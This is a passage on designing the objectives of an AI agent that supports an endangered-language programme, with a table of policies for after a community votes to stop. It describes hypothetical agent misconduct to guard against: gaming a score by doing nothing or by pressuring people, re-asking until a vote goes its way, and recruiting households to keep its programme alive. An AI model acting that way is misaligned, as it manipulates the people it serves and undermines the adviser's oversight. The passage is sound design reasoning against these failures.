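Dobrin and Kulick say that the ideal of collaborative research seems to leave a linguist in such a village with two bad choices, to scold people for letting their language die or to leave. An AI agent's objective can create a similar problem. Counting drift as a chosen lapse gives the agent a perfect score for doing nothing, while counting it as failure rewards the agent for pressuring people who are content. The designers should therefore record drift as a separate outcome, "undecided", and score the agent on whether it has told people what is happening and given them a real chance to decide.

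For the 400 speakers, the agent could begin by telling parents and grandparents how often they use the national language with their children, which they may not have noticed. With a family's permission, it could record one afternoon at home and report, for example, that 80 of the 100 remarks to a toddler were in the national language. Some families would be surprised and change how they talk. Others would not be concerned. The agent should then ask those families what they would like help with, pass on any request for English lessons, and keep the offer of a nursery open. It should not treat their indifference as permission to close an existing class that a few families use or to start a campaign.

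### What the agent should do after a vote to stop

If the speakers instead hold a proper vote and a clear majority wants the programme to end, the ministry has at least four policies to choose from.

| Policy | What it assumes | Abuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The vote was free, informed and representative | A ministry short of money steers people towards stopping |
| Stop, but keep records under community control | The speakers want records and can control them | The ministry keeps its archive and calls the language preserved |
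| Remove outside pressures and ask again | Pressure shaped the vote, and somebody can remove it in time | The agent calls every refusal unfree and asks until people agree |
| Continue for the minority who want it | They can go on without burdening everyone else | The agent recruits a minority to keep its programme alive |

Stopping at once respects the vote most directly. The agent should stop its letters, visits and new proposals the same day, since people who have voted to end a programme should not have to keep hearing from it. But some steps, such as dismissing the only trained teachers, are hard to reverse. A notice period of a few months before those steps would let the adviser check the vote without giving the agent time to campaign against it.

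The community should vote separately on whether to keep or make records. People may want to stop teaching and still leave something behind, as Hakim does with Kashi. The New Statesman (2026) describes a final tape left by the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, on which he wished his listeners goodness and beauty and announced that the language ended there. Others may want their words to die with them. The agent should not delete existing recordings just because the speakers have ended the lessons, or make new ones just because time is short.

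The third policy is the easiest to abuse because it sounds considerate. An agent that asks every year and stops once the answer goes its way will probably succeed eventually through chance differences in turnout, even if nobody changes their mind. Repeated consultation meetings have the same problem.

The rule for holding another vote should therefore be the same whichever side wins. Before the first vote, the speakers could list the pressures that would justify a second, such as a school that punishes children for using the language, and set a date for it. The ministry should remove those pressures in any case, because no school should punish children for speaking a language, even if their grandparents have given it up. After the second vote, only the speakers should be able to call a third.

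Keeping a practice going for a minority that wants it is often the fairest policy, since a majority that no longer wants to teach has little reason to forbid others to teach. But it may not work if the minority is small. In the earlier example, a household loses 3 units by teaching a child and gains 0.1 for every other household that teaches. If 40 households continue, each has a net gain of 0.9, but if only 12 do, each has a net loss of 1.9, unless they value the language more than the others did or someone shares the burden.

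The ministry could reasonably pay for a teacher, but only if the 12 households ask for one on their own initiative. The adviser should check that the agent did not prompt the request by offering jobs to their relatives. The majority also keeps its say over anything that involves everyone, such as publishing the dictionary. If the 12 households later give up, the agent should let them and should not look for another household to replace them.
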